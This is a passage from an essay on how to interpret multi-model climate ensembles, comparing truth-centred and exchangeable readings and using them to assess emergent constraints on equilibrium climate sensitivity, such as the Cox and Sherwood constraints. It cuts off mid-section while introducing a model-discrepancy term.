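The choice of reading also affects which research looks worthwhile. Observation error makes up more than half of the truth-centred variance, but only about 9% of the exchangeable variance. If a better temperature record halved the error in Ψ, the truth-centred standard deviation would fall from 0.26 to 0.20 °C, and the exchangeable one from 0.64 to 0.62 °C. On the exchangeable reading, the way to narrow the interval is to find out why models with the same Ψ have different values of ECS.

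### A check on the truth-centred reading

If the models scatter around the Earth in the predictor as well as the response, the Earth's Ψ should be close to the models' average Ψ. The published coefficients are enough to recover that average. When an analyst fits a straight line, the errors in its intercept and slope are correlated to a degree that depends on how far the data are from x = 0. The average predictor is the size of that correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations:

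0.95 × 0.46/2.62 = 0.167

The coefficients also give the spread of Ψ across the models. The residual spread divided by the standard deviation of the slope is 0.59/2.62 = 0.225. Dividing this ratio by √15 gives a standard deviation of 0.058 for Ψ, so its average over 16 models has a standard error of 0.058/√16 = 0.0145.

The observed 0.13 is lower by 0.037. That gap has a combined standard error of √(0.0145² + 0.016²) = 0.022, which puts the Earth about 1.7 standard errors from the models' average. If the truth-centred reading were correct, a gap at least this large would still turn up roughly one time in ten. That is some tension, but far from a refutation. (Williamson and Sansom put the average Ψ at around 0.15 by eye, from a plot of how it varies over time in the models. With that figure the gap would be less than one standard error.)

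On the exchangeable reading, the Earth's Ψ should typically differ from the models' average by about 0.06, so the observed difference of 0.037 is unremarkable.

If the models scatter around the Earth's Ψ, each of them is in effect a measurement of it. A truth-centred analyst who isn't put off by the gap should therefore also combine those 16 measurements with the real one. Sansom and colleagues found this effect when they compared their method with that of Tebaldi and colleagues. With M models, the truth-centred formula gave the models M times as much weight in estimating the Earth's present climate, which pulled the estimate towards the models' average.

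On the truth-centred reading, the models strongly affect the Cox constraint. Weighting their average Ψ of 0.167 and the observed 0.13 by precision gives the models 55% of the weight and the observation 45%. The combined estimate of the Earth's Ψ is 0.150, with a standard error of 0.011. At that value, the line gives an ECS of 3.04 °C, with a 66% range of about 2.85 to 3.23 °C. On the exchangeable reading, the models would get about 7% of the weight, which would raise the ECS estimate only 0.03 °C above the one from the observation alone.

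The truth-centred range of 2.55 to 3.05 °C in the table is therefore a compromise. Its narrow width depends on the assumption that the models centre on the Earth, but it doesn't account for what that assumption would imply about the Earth's Ψ. An analyst who applied the truth-centred reading consistently would get an even narrower range, centred a quarter of a degree higher, and would be trusting the models more than the observation. That defeats the purpose of an emergent constraint, which is to use an observation of the Earth to correct the models. The exchangeable reading is the better starting point for ECS because it uses the observation to determine x and doesn't require the Earth to sit exactly on the line.

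## Checking the two readings against observed climate

So far the case for the exchangeable reading rests on argument alone. An analyst can also compare what each reading predicts with measurements of the Earth's surface temperature, rainfall and air pressure from thousands of places.

### Errors of single models and of their average

A model's error is its value minus the Earth's. On the truth-centred reading, model i's error is eᵢ, and the errors of two models are independent, so their correlation is 0.

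On the exchangeable reading, the Earth has its own distance e₀ from the centre, so model i's error is eᵢ − e₀. Each error has variance 2σ². Any two errors share e₀, so their covariance is σ² and their correlation is σ²/(2σ²) = 0.5.

The average of n models has the typical errors found earlier, σ/√n on the truth-centred reading and σ√(1 + 1/n) on the exchangeable one. Dividing each by its value for a single model (n = 1) gives the average's error as a share of one model's:

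| Models averaged | Truth-centred | Exchangeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 16 | 25% | 73% |
| 45 | 15% | 71% |
| Ever more | towards 0% | towards 71% |

The correlation between the models' errors and the lowest error that averaging can reach are nearly the same measurement. If the models' errors are about equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, the error of the average approaches √ρ times one model's error as more models are included. With a correlation of 0.5, that limit is 0.71 times one model's error.

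A defender of the truth-centred reading can get the same floor by adding an error that all the models share. Annan complained in the blog post that researchers had spent years patching the reading with such bias terms. If the shared error has the same variance as the models' own errors, the patched version makes exactly the same predictions as the exchangeable reading. A floor above 71% would mean the Earth lies further from the centre than a typical model.

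Testing these predictions requires many places, because e₀ at one place is a single number that could be close to zero by luck. Christiansen (2020), in *The Blessings of high Dimensionality*, treats a whole map as one point in a space with a dimension for each place. When there are many dimensions, independent draws from one distribution nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. The average of the models lies near the centre. On the exchangeable reading, the average, the Earth and any one model therefore form an approximately right-angled triangle with two equal sides, which meet at the average. The model is about √2 times as far from the Earth as the average is, so the average's error is about 29% smaller than the model's.

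Comparisons of climate models with observations often find an advantage of about 30%. With 45 models, the truth-centred reading would predict 85%.

The triangle is only approximate because neighbouring places have similar climates, so a map contains far fewer independent pieces of information than grid points. Christiansen (2021), in *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, estimates that most climate data have around 25 to 100 effective dimensions. With 50 dimensions, the angle typically differs from 90° by about 8°. With five, it would differ by about 27°, and the 29% figure would be a much rougher guide.

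By the identity for squared errors, averaging brings some advantage on either reading, so the size of the advantage matters. In the IPCC's fifth report, the average did better than the identity guarantees and beat all or almost all of the models on many variables. Rougier, in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error*, shows that this can happen even if the models' biases don't cancel. It is enough that each model's overall bias is smaller than its errors from place to place, and that there are many models and places.

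For CMIP3, Knutti and colleagues found that the error of the multi-model average levelled off at more than half of a single model's error. By the √ρ rule, that implies an average error correlation above a quarter. *Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) treats this floor, together with error correlations that don't average to zero, as incompatible with the truth-centred reading. That seems right for the pure version of that reading. But "more than half" only loosely matches the 71% that the other reading predicts, so it doesn't confirm that reading.

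### How a rank histogram works

The ranking check that weather forecasters use is a more direct test of the exchangeable reading and needs no assumption about bell curves. For climate models, places on a map stand in for repeated occasions:

1. Pick a place and sort the models' values there from lowest to highest.
2. Note where the observation falls among them. With ten models there are eleven possible positions, from below all of them to above all of them.
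3. Repeat this at every place on the map, weighting each place by its area.
4. Plot how often the observation took each position.

The counting argument used for the nine climate sensitivities also gives the predictions here. On the exchangeable reading, the plot should be flat, with about 9% in each of the eleven bins. On the truth-centred reading, the position has the same odds as the number of heads in ten coin tosses, so the middle bin should hold 25% and each end bin 0.1%.

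Departures from flatness have fairly simple meanings:

- **U-shaped:** the observation is too often near or beyond the edge of the ensemble, so the ensemble is too narrow.
- **Domed:** the observation is too often near the middle. Either the ensemble is too wide or the models centre on the truth, and the histogram can't distinguish the two.
- **Sloping, or with a peak at one end:** the models are too high or too low overall.

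Errors in the observations push them towards the edges of the ensemble's range and could make a good ensemble look too narrow. Yokohata and colleagues allow for this by adding a random error of the same size to every model's value. They estimate that size from the disagreement between two observational datasets, and concede that the estimate is probably too small because the datasets may share some errors.

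A flat histogram can also mislead. Suppose an ensemble is too wide over land and too narrow over the sea. The dome-shaped histogram for land and the U-shaped one for the sea could add up to a flat histogram, although the ensemble is wrong everywhere. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) notes that unreliable ensembles can produce flat histograms and that reliable ones can produce histograms that aren't flat. Passing the test is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient.

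### The CMIP3 histograms

Annan and Hargreaves (2010), in *Reliability of the CMIP3 ensemble*, applied the test to surface air temperature, precipitation and sea level pressure. They found that CMIP3 was "a rather good sample" under the exchangeable reading, though the ensemble was slightly too wide and had modest biases. Annan described the departures from flatness as statistically significant but small.

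How much we can trust that significance depends on how many independent places the map contains. If the observed temperature is above every model's at one grid point, it is probably above them at the next one too. Chi-square, the usual test statistic for flatness, is proportional to the assumed number of independent places. Annan and Hargreaves started with 40, a figure from weather forecasting. They then calibrated the test on the models themselves by treating each one in turn as the observation and ranking it among the rest. A test at the 5% level should reject about 5% of the models. To get that result, they needed a number closer to five, which makes the statistic for the same histogram about one-eighth as large.

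In later slides, Annan and Hargreaves estimated the effective number of independent ways in which a small set of models differ in their long-term averages. They got 4.6 for temperature, 7.5 for precipitation and 3.4 for pressure. These figures are far below Christiansen's 25 to 100, but the two sets of figures describe different things, and using a small set of models makes the estimates too low.

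Yokohata and colleagues settled on an effective sample size of ten, which would give the standard chi-square test little power. If a ten-model ensemble produced exactly the coin-toss histogram described above, the statistic would be only 9.4, below the 18.3 needed to reject flatness at the 5% level, so the test would miss a perfect example of the truth-centred reading. Yokohata and colleagues therefore also tested separately for slopes, central peaks and overfull ends. A test for central peaks would detect the same histogram, with a statistic of about 8.7 against a threshold of 3.8.

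The extended check covered nine variables, including sunlight and heat radiation at the top of the atmosphere and the effect of clouds on both. It used two sets of CMIP3 models, one with full oceans and one with simplified oceans. For the models with full oceans, it also included the temperature trend from 1960 to 1999. Only one of the 19 resulting histograms, the one for surface temperature in the models with simplified oceans, differed significantly from flat. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about one such result in 19.

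Some ensembles fail the test. Yokohata and colleagues also examined four ensembles, each made by varying uncertain parameters within a single climate model. All four failed on sea level pressure and clear-sky sunlight, with observations outside the ensemble's entire range over much of the globe. The likely reason is that the modellers had varied parameters that mainly affect clouds, whereas air pressure depends on how the model moves air around. Changing only those parameters left the pressure errors much as they were, even in an ensemble with 128 members.

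The CMIP3 results are therefore evidence against the ensemble being far too narrow for present-day climate. They are weaker evidence that the Earth is exactly like one more draw, because a moderate departure would be hard to detect with so few independent places.

### The exception for global averages

CMIP5 has more models, and Christiansen (2020), in *Understanding the distribution of multi-model ensembles*, used it to separate the readings by three measures: the error of the average relative to single models, the rate at which that error falls as models are added, and the correlation between models' errors. He did not force the data into either reading. His statistical model lets the Earth and the climate models have different spreads and allows a bias B between them. The squared error of an average of K models is then

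B² + σ²_obs + σ²_mod/K

where σ_obs is the spread of the distribution from which the observations come and σ_mod is the spread of the models. The pure truth-centred reading sets B and σ_obs to zero. The exchangeable reading sets B to zero and makes the two spreads equal.

For surface temperature from 1980 to 2005, Christiansen drew random subsets of the 45 models, 100 for each subset size, and computed the error of each subset's average. The formula tracked how the error fell as the subsets grew for the monthly climatology, the average map for each month of the year.

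He also plotted rank histograms at several scales. They looked approximately truth-centred for annual averages over the whole globe, but supported the exchangeable reading for monthly departures from normal at individual grid points. The exchangeable reading fit better as the scale became smaller.

Christiansen's explanation is that modellers tune their models, adjusting uncertain parameters until features such as the global average temperature are close to the observed values. Tuning gives modellers the kind of knowledge of the truth that the truth-centred reading requires, but only for the features they tune the model to match. They don't tune the details at a particular place and month.

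This raises a doubt about the Cox constraint, because its predictor Ψ is calculated from annual global temperatures, the scale at which the ensemble looks truth-centred. But Christiansen tested the temperatures themselves, not how much they vary from year to year or how long warm spells last. The regression coefficients imply a spread in Ψ across models of about 0.058, nearly half the Earth's observed value of 0.13, so if modellers tuned their models to the Earth's Ψ, they did not match it closely.

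### Past climate and future response

Tuning also leads to the most serious objection to all these tests, which is that they compare models with a climate the modellers had already seen, while the analyst wants to know a response to carbon dioxide that has not yet been observed. *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful* (Nowack and Watson-Parris, 2025) compares tuning to overfitting in machine learning, where a program does well on its training data and badly on new data. A model tuned to match the historical warming could do better than other models on these tests and still predict the future climate less accurately.

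Tuning could also explain the slight dome in the CMIP3 histograms, which Annan took to mean that the ensemble was, if anything, too wide. If modellers adjusted their models to fit the observations more closely, a dome would appear for the present whether or not the ensemble was wide enough for the future.

Annan conceded that the histograms did not show that the future predictions were good, only that there was "no particular cause for concern". Yokohata and colleagues give a similar answer. If an ensemble's range misses today's climate, its range for the future is hard to defend. Passing the test counts modestly in an ensemble's favour.

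A better reply tests the models on a climate that nobody tuned them to match. Annan and Hargreaves compared simulated temperature changes with reconstructions for the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when ice sheets covered much of North America and carbon dioxide was lower than today. They concluded that the exchangeable reading still worked fairly well. This is encouraging because the change in climate was large. But few models had simulated this period, and the change was toward a colder, icier world, so the feedbacks may have differed in strength from those under warming.

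An ensemble could also be truth-centred for the present and exchangeable for the future, a possibility that Benjamin Sanderson and Reto Knutti examined in 2012. For an emergent constraint, this means applying the truth-centred reading to the predictor and the exchangeable reading to the response. Suppose tuning has centred the models on the Earth's Ψ but not on its other properties that affect ECS. The Earth still has its own distance from the regression line, with a standard deviation of 0.59 °C, so the wide interval still applies.

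The consistent truth-centred calculation treats the models as extra measurements of the Earth's Ψ, which moves the estimate of Ψ from 0.13 to 0.150. With the wide interval, this gives an ECS of 3.04 °C and a 66% range of about 2.45 to 3.63 °C. But a model tuned to the temperature record repeats information the analyst already has from that record, so it is not a new measurement of the Earth. An analyst who thinks the models are centred because of tuning should use the observed 0.13 and keep the exchangeable range of 2.19 to 3.41 °C.

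### Letting each model play the Earth

No observation can test a prediction of the Earth's ECS, but every model's ECS is known. An analyst can therefore check the Cox constraint as Smith and colleagues checked their method, by predicting each model from the others. The analyst removes one model, treats its Ψ as the observation, and uses the line fitted to the other 15 to calculate a 66% interval for its ECS. If the method works, the interval should contain the model's known ECS for 10 or 11 of the 16 models, although any count from about 7 to 14 would be unsurprising.

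This is called a *model-as-truth* or *perfect-model* test. It is most useful when the models standing in for the Earth differ from those used to fit the line. In 2006 Knutti and others found a strong relation between the size of the seasonal temperature cycle and climate sensitivity across many versions of one climate model. According to Yokohata and colleagues, the relation had no skill in predicting the sensitivities of the CMIP3 models. An analyst who had tested it only on other versions of the same model would have been misled. For the same reason, when the model standing in for the Earth has a near-copy in the ensemble, the analyst should leave both out of the fit, because the copy contains nearly the same information as the model being predicted.

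The test can't detect an error that all the models share. Suppose every model leaves out a feedback that would add 0.5 °C to its ECS. Correcting the mistake adds 0.5 °C to all 16 values, which raises the fitted line and every prediction by 0.5 °C. Each removed model's true value also rises by 0.5 °C, so each prediction misses by as much as before. The faulty and corrected ensembles therefore get the same score, even though their predictions for the real Earth differ by 0.5 °C.

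The same thing happens if the shared error grows in proportion to Ψ. The slope of the line changes, but the distances of the removed models from their predictions do not. A perfect score is therefore evidence that the models are conditionally exchangeable with each other, but it does not test whether the Earth is conditionally exchangeable with them.

Sanderson (2013), in *On the estimation of systematic error in regression-based predictions of climate sensitivity*, built a regression from several thousand versions of a climate model and used the CMIP3 models to estimate its systematic error. He cautioned that this estimate leaves out biases common to all models. More recently, Katzenberger, Perez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, in *Developing Guidelines for Working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*, warn that such biases can persist in the average across models when most of them share components,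 parameterizations or ways of tuning.

Nowack and Watson-Parris still want researchers to give a physical argument for every proposed constraint and also test it on data not used to fit it. This is reasonable, because strong correlations easily arise by chance in a small ensemble. They also favour a different kind of constraint, *controlling-factor analysis*, which uses many data points from the historical record, rather than one point per model, to learn how something like cloud cover depends on the conditions around it. A relation learned from a model's simulated past can then be tested on the same model's simulated future.

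If the relation survives that test across many models, the analyst can fit it to observations of the real Earth. The Earth's own data then determine the strength of the relation, which removes one way for an error shared by the models to affect the result. But the evidence that such a relation holds after strong warming comes only from simulated futures, and Nowack and Watson-Parris list blind spots in the model ensembles among the problems still to solve.

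## Deciding whether the Earth can count as one more model

Once you know a climate's Ψ, would you change your prediction of its ECS if you learned that the climate was the real Earth's? Tests on past climate can't settle this, but the analyst knows a lot about how people built the models and what they left out, which supports arguments on both sides.

### The spread of models as a picture of uncertainty

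The main argument for counting the Earth as one more model is Annan and Hargreaves' view that the spread of the models reflects the modellers' uncertainty about the climate. If that uncertainty is about the right size, the Earth should fall among the models much as another model would. The rank histograms are consistent with this for the present climate.

This treats the ensemble as a survey of expert opinion, and most groups answer with only their best model. Suppose 16 experts all believe that ECS is 3 °C, give or take 1 °C. If you ask each of them for a single number, you will get 16 answers of 3 °C and no information about their uncertainty. The variance of the experts' pooled beliefs is the variance of their best guesses plus the average variance each expert attaches to his or her own guess, and an ensemble of best guesses leaves out the second term.

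For ECS the problem is milder than the example suggests. Modellers mostly choose rules for processes and then see what ECS results, so ECS varies widely across their models. But that spread could still be too narrow or too wide.

Shared code is a harder problem for the argument. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, note that people often justify using many models by expecting them to be independent estimates, although research groups borrow from each other. The borrowing also breaks exchangeability. If two models share a cloud scheme, one model's ECS is better evidence about the other's than about the Earth's, because the Earth's clouds don't come from that scheme. Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, complain that climate scientists often mention independence but rarely define it.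 An analyst who wants to add the Earth to the set can usefully call the models independent if they are no better evidence about each other than about the Earth. Most ensembles probably don't meet this definition.

### Replicate Earths

*Climate model dependence and the replicate Earth paradigm* (Bishop and Abramowitz, 2013) proposes a set of perfect models, called replicate Earths, to which the Earth would belong. A replicate is an imagined planet with the same physics as ours and the same history of greenhouse gases, sunlight and volcanic eruptions. Only its weather differs, because weather is chaotic and a tiny difference at the start leads to different storms and different warm years.

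The real Earth is exchangeable with its replicates by construction. Averaging many replicates therefore cancels their weather and leaves the climate change they share, and the observed record should lie about as far from that average as a typical replicate does. An analyst can check both consequences.

Real ensembles may lack these properties, so Bishop and Abramowitz adjust the ensembles. They use the correlation between models' errors to measure how far the models duplicate each other, and weight the models accordingly. They then transform the ensemble so that its mean and variance have the same relation to the observations as those of a set of replicates. For example, suppose the weighted average typically misses a year's observed temperature by 0.15 °C, while the models typically lie 0.10 °C from the average. Multiplying every model's departure from the average by 1.5 would make the two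 distances match. An abstract posted by BC3Research (2019) describes a test of whether this transformation improves projections for the 21st century, with models standing in for the Earth. Like any such test, it would not reveal an error common to all the models.

The idea of replicate Earths gives exchangeability a definite meaning for yearly temperatures, but it doesn't work for ECS. Replicate Earths have the same physics and therefore the same ECS. Their measured values of Ψ would differ a little, because each planet's record contains different weather. A plot of ECS against Ψ across replicates would be a flat line, so measuring Ψ would not help to estimate ECS.

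An emergent constraint therefore needs a different imaginary set of planets, whose physics differs in ways that scientists still consider possible. The statistics of that set depend on what scientists believe about clouds, oceans and so on, and can't be derived from the laws of chaotic weather, so the analyst again has to rely on the survey of experts.

### One missing process

Williamson and Sansom argue that an analyst who treats the Earth as conditionally exchangeable with the models must believe that the models are not systematically missing any real process that could make the Earth's behaviour distinguishable from theirs. They report that Rougier, Goldstein and House dismissed this assumption out of hand, and *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles* therefore treats the Earth as only coexchangeable with the models, which is a looser relation. For regressions,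 Williamson and Sansom conclude that the standard interval understates the uncertainty if a researcher can name even one systematic bias in the models, or one missing process that affects the response.

Such processes are easy to name for some responses. *The potential for structural errors in emergent constraints* (Sanderson, Pendergrass and colleagues, 2021) discusses an attempt to predict future carbon dioxide concentrations from the models' errors in the present concentration. Plants need phosphorus to grow, and a shortage of it could greatly reduce the carbon that the Amazon takes up in future. No CMIP5 model included this limit, and only one included the similar limit set by nitrogen. Even if a model and the Earth had the same present concentration, knowing which was the Earth would give you a physical reason to expect its forests to absorb carbon differently.

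The same omissions matter much less for ECS, because the experiment that defines ECS fixes carbon dioxide at twice its original level, however much the forests absorb.

Clouds are a better candidate for ECS. Between CMIP5 and CMIP6, many groups changed how their models represent clouds that contain both ice and liquid water, and Sanderson and colleagues cite evidence that these changes explain the high ECS of several CMIP6 models. An analyst with only CMIP5 would have seen little sign of this in the ensemble's spread.

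I find the missing-process argument convincing as a refutation of exact exchangeability, but it doesn't tell us how wrong the interval is.

How much a missing process matters depends on the size of its effect compared with the scatter that the interval already includes. If a missing feedback could shift the Earth's ECS by about 0.1 °C in either direction, the residual spread would barely grow, from 0.59 °C to √(0.59² + 0.1²) = 0.60 °C. If the shift could be 0.5 °C, the spread would grow to 0.77 °C, nearly a third wider. Sanderson and colleagues concede that someone could always imagine a more complete model than the current ones. The objection will therefore apply to every future ensemble too, so the analyst has to ask how much a particular omission could matter.

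### How a shared simplification produces a tight line

Such errors are possible even when the fit is close. If 16 models built by different groups all lie near one line, the line may reflect the physics of the climate, but Sanderson and colleagues show that a close fit can also result from what the models have in common.

In an ensemble made by varying the settings of a single climate model, the predictor and the response both depend on the same few settings. Correlations between them are therefore easy to find, but many fail in other models, as the seasonal-cycle relation did. An ensemble of models from many centres can have the same problem if the models all represent the relevant process with the same simple rule and differ only in the numbers they use in it.

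Their worked case uses two toy climates. In one, the ocean is a single layer:

C dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the warming, C the heat capacity, F the extra heating from carbon dioxide, and λ the extra heat lost to space per degree, as in the theory behind the Cox constraint. The other climate adds a deep ocean with warming T₀ and heat capacity C₀:

C dT/dt = F − λT − εγ(T − T₀)

C₀ dT₀/dt = γ(T − T₀)

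The constant γ controls how fast heat flows into the deep ocean, and ε adjusts how strongly that flow holds back surface warming.

Sanderson and colleagues built 50 versions of each climate with different settings. They raised the heating steadily for 140 years, as if carbon dioxide were growing by 1% a year until it quadrupled, then held the heating constant for another 140 years. They added random fluctuations throughout. They asked how well the first 70 years predicted the warming at year 280.

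The warming at year 70 strongly predicted the warming at year 280 in the one-layer ensemble, but the relation was much weaker in the two-layer ensemble. A measure of temperature variability similar to Ψ also predicted the final warming well in the one-layer ensemble, but had little or no correlation with it in the two-layer ensemble.

A rough calculation shows why. The heating reaches 3.5 watts per square metre at year 70 and 7 at year 140. Ignore the short delay while the shallow layer warms, and suppose that the deep ocean has hardly warmed by year 70. The deep ocean then removes heat at a rate of k = εγ per degree of surface warming, so the warming at year 70 is about 3.5/(λ + k). In the end the deep ocean catches up and stops absorbing heat, and the warming settles at 7/λ. Three planets can then look identical at year 70:

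| Planet | λ | k | Warming at year 70 | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.0 | none | 1.75 °C | 3.5 °C |
| Two layers, weak heat uptake | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.75 °C | 5.0 °C |
| Two layers, strong heat uptake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 °C | 7.0 °C |

In this approximation, every one-layer planet eventually warms by exactly twice as much as it has by year 70, so an ensemble of them falls on a perfect line. An analyst with only that ensemble would predict 3.5 °C for a real planet that would eventually warm by 5 or 7 °C. The perfect fit would make the analyst more confident, although the fit exists only because the models lack a deep ocean.

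Even if the analyst knew λ, the prediction could be wrong. Suppose someone measured the real λ as 1.0 and the planet had strong heat uptake. The one-layer line would predict 7 °C of warming at year 140, but the planet would have warmed by only about 3.5 °C.

CMIP models do have deep oceans, so this case doesn't show what, if anything, is wrong with the Cox constraint. A closer parallel is a constraint that Cox and other co-authors published in 2013 on how much carbon tropical land will lose as it warms. They predicted the loss from how the growth of atmospheric carbon dioxide varies with tropical temperature from year to year. The relation was very strong in CMIP5, but many of those models used similar rules for how fast warm soil releases carbon. A simple function of soil temperature and plant growth could explain most of the soil carbon in the models, but it didn't match the observed amounts.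 Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the constraint may in effect have calibrated one simple model of soil.

The danger is smaller when the predictor and the response are nearly the same quantity. If the analyst predicts future warming from past warming, and greenhouse gases keep rising at a similar rate, an error that all the models share will often affect both in the same way, so the line may still pass close to the Earth. Ψ and ECS are much less alike, because Ψ describes a planet's response to random fluctuations over a few years and ECS describes its response to a lasting change over centuries. The line between them therefore depends more heavily on how the models connect the two.

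### Two constraints that disagree

If the Earth behaved like one more model, different constraints should give roughly similar estimates of its ECS. In 2014 Steven Sherwood and two co-authors proposed an index of how strongly air mixes between the moist layer near the surface and the drier air above. In models with more mixing, the lower layer dries out faster as the climate warms and loses more of its low clouds. Because these clouds reflect sunlight, these models have a higher ECS.

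Williamson and Sansom applied the standard regression to this index in the CMIP5 models and obtained a 66% interval of 3.59 to 5.02 °C. This interval does not overlap the Cox constraint's 2.2 to 3.38 °C, which also comes from models of that generation.

The two estimates do not strictly contradict each other. A 66% interval leaves about a 17% chance that the true value is above it and a 17% chance that it is below. If both distributions are roughly bell-shaped, an ECS of 3.5 °C or more has a probability of about 12% under Cox, and 3.5 °C or less has a probability of about 14% under Sherwood, so neither would be very surprising. The 90% intervals, about 1.8 to 3.8 °C and 3.1 to 5.5 °C, overlap by 0.7 °C.

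The central estimates of the two predictions differ by 1.5 °C, and how surprising that is depends on how their errors are related. If the errors were independent, a gap at least that large would occur about 12% of the time. But anything that raises the Earth's ECS without affecting either predictor puts the Earth above both lines, so the errors are probably positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of such a gap falls to about 3%, which makes the disagreement hard to attribute to chance.

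Each interval rests on a different judgement of conditional exchangeability. The Cox line requires the cases to be exchangeable given Ψ, and the Sherwood line requires the same given the mixing index. Someone who knew of only one predictor could reasonably make the judgement that goes with it. Someone who knows both and trusts Sherwood's physics would predict different ECS for two models with the same Ψ but different mixing, and so could not judge the cases exchangeable given Ψ alone. Williamson and Sansom call the two distributions incompatible for this reason.

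This is also why averaging the two estimates doesn't work. Averaging the ends of their intervals gives 2.9 to 4.2 °C, which doesn't correspond to any stated belief about how the Earth is related to the models. Weighting the estimates by their precision is worse. It gives a 66% interval of about 2.9 to 3.9 °C, which is narrower than either original, so we would be more confident after combining two analyses that disagree than after reading either one alone. Precision weighting also assumes that the estimates are independent, and these draw on many of the same models.

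Williamson and Sansom would accept a summary of the two intervals as an honest survey of scientists' opinions, but not as an objective estimate of ECS. To get a single estimate, an analyst could fit one regression with both predictors. This would replace two conflicting judgements with the single judgement that the cases are exchangeable given both Ψ and mixing. But a regression with two predictors would be harder to fit with so few models, and it would still apply to the Earth only if the Earth followed the same relationship as the models.

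The physics gives some evidence about which judgement is weaker. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the Sherwood constraint depends on CMIP5 having covered the important cloud feedbacks. Some experiments that varied the settings of a single model found that the range of ECS depended mainly on deep storm clouds or mid-level clouds, and the mixing index predicts ECS less well in such experiments. If the Earth has a strong feedback from these clouds, it could lie well off Sherwood's line.

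Ψ is less exposed to this problem because global temperature reflects all the feedbacks together. But the variability that the theory describes is hard to isolate in observations, because the real record is short and volcanoes, pollution and greenhouse gases have all disturbed it. The relation was also much weaker in CMIP6, although those models cover a wider range of ECS. Neither constraint is well enough supported to justify discarding the other. When Williamson and Sansom allow for a modest doubt about whether each relation holds in reality, the two intervals widen and overlap.

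### What an analyst may report

Some philosophers of science question whether an ensemble can support a probability at all. Eric Winsberg points out that modellers don't draw their models at random from a space of possible models, and that nothing about how they work makes the results likely to form a bell curve around the truth. An analyst who accepts this could still report the Cox regression as a finding about CMIP5, giving the line and the scatter of the models around it, but would not assign a probability to the Earth's ECS.

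One answer is that statistics doesn't require anyone to have drawn a sample. Suppose a physicist repeatedly measures the Earth's radius by timing a pendulum. She assumes that the disturbances to her measurements behave like random draws, although she didn't draw them from any actual population. Her result is as good as that assumption. Random sampling makes such an assumption easy to defend, but other knowledge can support it too. The statistical model only has to describe correctly how probable the data would be for each possible true value.

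Dethier (2023) similarly defends probabilities in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*. He points out that analysts can replace a statistical model that fits badly, as climate scientists did when they turned from the truth-centred reading to the exchangeable one. This answers part of Winsberg's doubt, since the exchangeable reading doesn't need the models to centre on the truth, but analysts still have to defend the claim that the Earth belongs with the models. On Dethier's approach, an analyst may report a 66% probability that ECS lies between 2.2 and 3.38 °C only if that defence succeeds for ECS.

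Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav have gone further than Winsberg. On their *possibilist* view, a simulation shows only that something could happen, because every climate model contains assumptions known to be false. An analyst could report that an ECS of 2.5 or 3 °C is a real possibility, but not that either value is more likely than 5 °C. The analyst also could not rule out 7 °C just because no model reaches it.

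Dethier has three replies. All scientific models contain false assumptions, and some still tell us about the actual world. Astronomers calculate the speeds of planets by treating them as points with no size. Climate models going back to the 1970s have also predicted the relation between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well.

Dethier's second reply concerns the studies that work out how much of past warming people have caused. Greenhouse gases warm the surface and cool the upper atmosphere, while other influences leave different patterns. Researchers take these patterns from climate models and find the mixture that best matches the observations. If models could show only what is possible, these studies could conclude only that people may have caused the warming. Dethier thinks that view therefore gives up too much successful science.

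Finally, he argues that possibilism handles extreme outcomes badly. Even with well-behaved random draws, you would need 14 models for an even chance of seeing an outcome with a 5% probability. A small ensemble will often contain no such outcome, and the possibilist then can't say anything about it. A probability distribution at least assigns probabilities to extreme outcomes, and the analyst can widen it if there is evidence that the ensemble is too narrow.

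These replies defeat possibilism as a rule for every use of climate models, but they are weaker against it in the case of ECS. Dethier accepts that extrapolating from past performance is doubtful in climate science, and that in some cases a model may support only a claim about what is possible. He also allows that scientists advising on policy may have reason to prefer coarser statements, if they calculate with probabilities and round at the end.

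A more modest claim needs much less than exchangeability. In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier considers an ensemble in which every model has an equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. This agreement supports the claim that the Earth's ECS is inside that range rather than outside it, as long as each model is more likely to fall in the range when the Earth's ECS does, and the models' shared errors don't explain the agreement better. But all the models also fall between 1 and 5 °C, so their agreement gives no reason to prefer one of these overlapping ranges to the other.

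An emergent constraint has to assign a probability to a particular range, which agreement among models can't do. The analyst therefore needs to justify an estimate of how far the Earth may lie from the line fitted to the models. Exact exchangeability sets that distance equal to a typical model's. Because climate scientists know that models share code and simplifications, this distance is better used as a starting point and widened wherever the analyst can name a reason why the Earth might differ from the models.

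## Allowing for errors that all the models share

An analyst can widen the interval by giving the Earth its own error term, larger than a model's. The statistician Richard Chandler proposed this in 2013, and Rougier, Goldstein and House proposed it independently in *Second-Order Exchangeability Analysis for Multimodel Ensembles*. Both proposals distinguish the differences among the models from the error that the whole group may share.

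### A representative model and a discrepancy

Rougier, Goldstein and House (2010), in *A new statistical framework for analysing multi-model ensembles*, had already presented the idea at a conference. They pick out a set of models that they are willing to treat as second-order exchangeable, so that each model is a common part plus a remainder of its own. They call the common part the "representative" model and relate the Earth to it:

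mᵢ = M + eᵢ and T = M + U

M is the representative model, the average that models of this kind would approach if more were added without limit. Nobody could run it as a program. U is the *discrepancy*, the difference between the Earth and the representative model, and it includes the effect of any process that every model leaves out. U is uncorrelated with M and with the models' remainders.

The Earth is then *coexchangeable* with the models. *Coexchangeable process modelling for uncertainty quantification in joint climate reconstruction* (Astfalck, Williamson and colleagues, 2023) defines this to mean that the truth has the same covariance with every model. If you learn that one model's ECS is higher than you expected, you raise your estimate of the Earth's ECS by the same amount whichever model it was. You can swap the labels of any two models without changing your beliefs, but you can't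 swap a model with the Earth, because U may be larger than a model's remainder.

Both earlier readings are special cases. Write κ for the standard deviation of U divided by σ, the spread of the models.

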